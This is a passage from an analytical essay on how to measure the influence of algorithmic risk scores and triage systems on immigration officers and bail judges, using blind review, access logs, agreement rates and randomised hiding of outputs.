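If the first officer has already seen the output, a colleague can decide the same file again without seeing it, which is called *blind review*. Blind review of a random sample of flagged files gives much the same information as hiding the flag. If officers who see the flag refuse 42% of the files and equally strict blind reviewers refuse 30%, the office can calculate the same minimum of 29%.

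Blind review is weaker evidence about a single applicant than it seems. Suppose two officers deciding without the flag would disagree on 20 of every 100 files. If an officer who saw the flag refuses an application and a reviewer who didn't see it approves, the reviewer may just be more lenient. If five such reviewers all approve, the officer probably would have approved too without the flag, but an unusually strict officer might still have refused.

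The office must hide the first officer's notes and decision from the reviewer, as well as the score, because a note that calls a deposit "unexplained" may pass on a suspicion that began with the flag. It may also have to remove the file from any queue whose name reveals its risk level. Outsiders can't tell whether IRCC's quality check on its work-permit tools meets these conditions.

### What a log can settle

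A computer can record when an officer opened the output, which documents she opened and how long each stayed on her screen. Occasionally these records are enough to answer the applicant's question. If she entered her refusal at 10:14 and first opened the score at 10:20, the score on that screen can't have caused the refusal. The office would only have to check that she hadn't seen it elsewhere, such as in a list of pending files.

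Logs are more useful when an office also hides the system's output on randomly chosen files. Suppose officers open the last attachment on 70% of files when a "routine" label is hidden and on 40% when they can see it. The label then causes them to skip the attachment on at least 30 files in every 100. This effect might not show up in the decisions alone, because most of the skipped attachments would contain nothing important.

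For a single file, a log of an unopened attachment doesn't show that the label was the reason, because the officer may have been in a hurry. A long viewing time is also ambiguous, because she may have studied the bank statement for four minutes or answered the telephone with it open. If managers begin to judge officers by their logs, officers will learn to open every document for a few seconds, whether or not they read it.

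The Utah researchers obtained nearly all the information available to judges, including the charges, the police officers' sworn statements and the other materials in the files. This helps them compare similar cases, but it doesn't show what a judge noticed.

### Why agreement shows so little

The two bail trials show that agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence, because they recorded judges' agreement with the PSA both when the judges could see it and when they couldn't. The Utah figures are approximate.

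| Trial | Agreement, PSA hidden | Agreement, PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 6 points |

Showing judges the PSA changed their agreement with it by about the same amount in Dane County and Utah. Most of the agreement in Dane County would have occurred anyway, because the judge and the PSA used some of the same facts about the same people. An auditor who had only the middle column of results, with the PSA shown, would probably miss this and conclude that the Dane County judge relied on the PSA heavily and that the Utah judges paid it little attention.

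High agreement is even less surprising when a tool learned its rules from officers' past decisions, as part of Canada's visitor-visa system did. A tool that predicts officers' decisions well will agree with them even if they never see its output. Policy capturing has a related problem if the score is one of the factors, because the system calculates the score from facts that the officer also reads in the file.

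Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove influence either. In the cases where Berger and colleagues needed a tie-breaker and the AI was wrong, the second person gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time without having seen its judgment. An applicant who finds the same mistake in the system's output and the officer's letter has reason to suspect influence, but the officer could have made that mistake without the system.

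A tool can affect decisions even when officers often reject its recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore these recommendations, and that the tools have therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention. In Utah, judges imposed cash bail in most of the cases where the Public Safety Assessment recommended release, but some defendants avoided bail because of the tool.

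Agreement checks are better at showing where to look for influence. If officers' agreement with the score jumps from 70% to 85% in the month after an office moves the score to the top of the screen, someone should investigate, although a change in the applicants or the rules could also explain the jump.

### When an office can't hide the output

Hiding a useful output can harm people. In Northampton County, access to a risk score led to fewer later reports of child maltreatment, so hiding the score from some supervisors now would withhold something that appears to protect children. A law might also require officers to use a tool on every file, or forbid a department from treating similar applicants differently for research.

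These objections are weakest before a department knows whether its tool helps. Half of the people in the Dane County trial got the kind of hearing they would have had anyway, and the final report found no harm or benefit to either group. A department could also introduce a tool in a few randomly chosen offices at a time and compare them with the offices still waiting. This would supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm.

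Another option is to hide outputs only where the system is least certain. McLaughlin and Spiess show in their model that this can improve decisions, because an officer who fears the consequences of contradicting a recommendation makes better use of her own information when there isn't one. If that holds in practice, hiding some of those outputs at random would do applicants little harm. The office would learn how the system influences officers on uncertain files, but not on files where its answers are most confident and perhaps most persuasive.

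*Triage* is harder to study with any of these methods because it happens before an officer forms a first judgment. A system that sorts applications can determine which officer gets a file, how long it waits and which other files accompany it. An officer may record her judgment before she opens the score, but if the file reached her in a queue of "complex" cases, she already has a reason to expect trouble. Blind reviewers face the same problem if they work through that queue.

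To measure the effect of triage, an office would have to randomise the sorting by sending some files to an ordinary mixed queue whatever tier the system gave them, without officers being able to tell which files these were. Comparing them with files of the same tier that were sorted as usual would capture the combined effect of the queue, the waiting time, the officer's expectations and any difference between the officers who staff each queue. A higher refusal rate among "complex" files might therefore come from the label or from sending them to stricter officers. For an applicant who wants to know whether triage led to his refusal, both count as effects of the system, but only the effect of the label would be an influence on the officer who decided his case.
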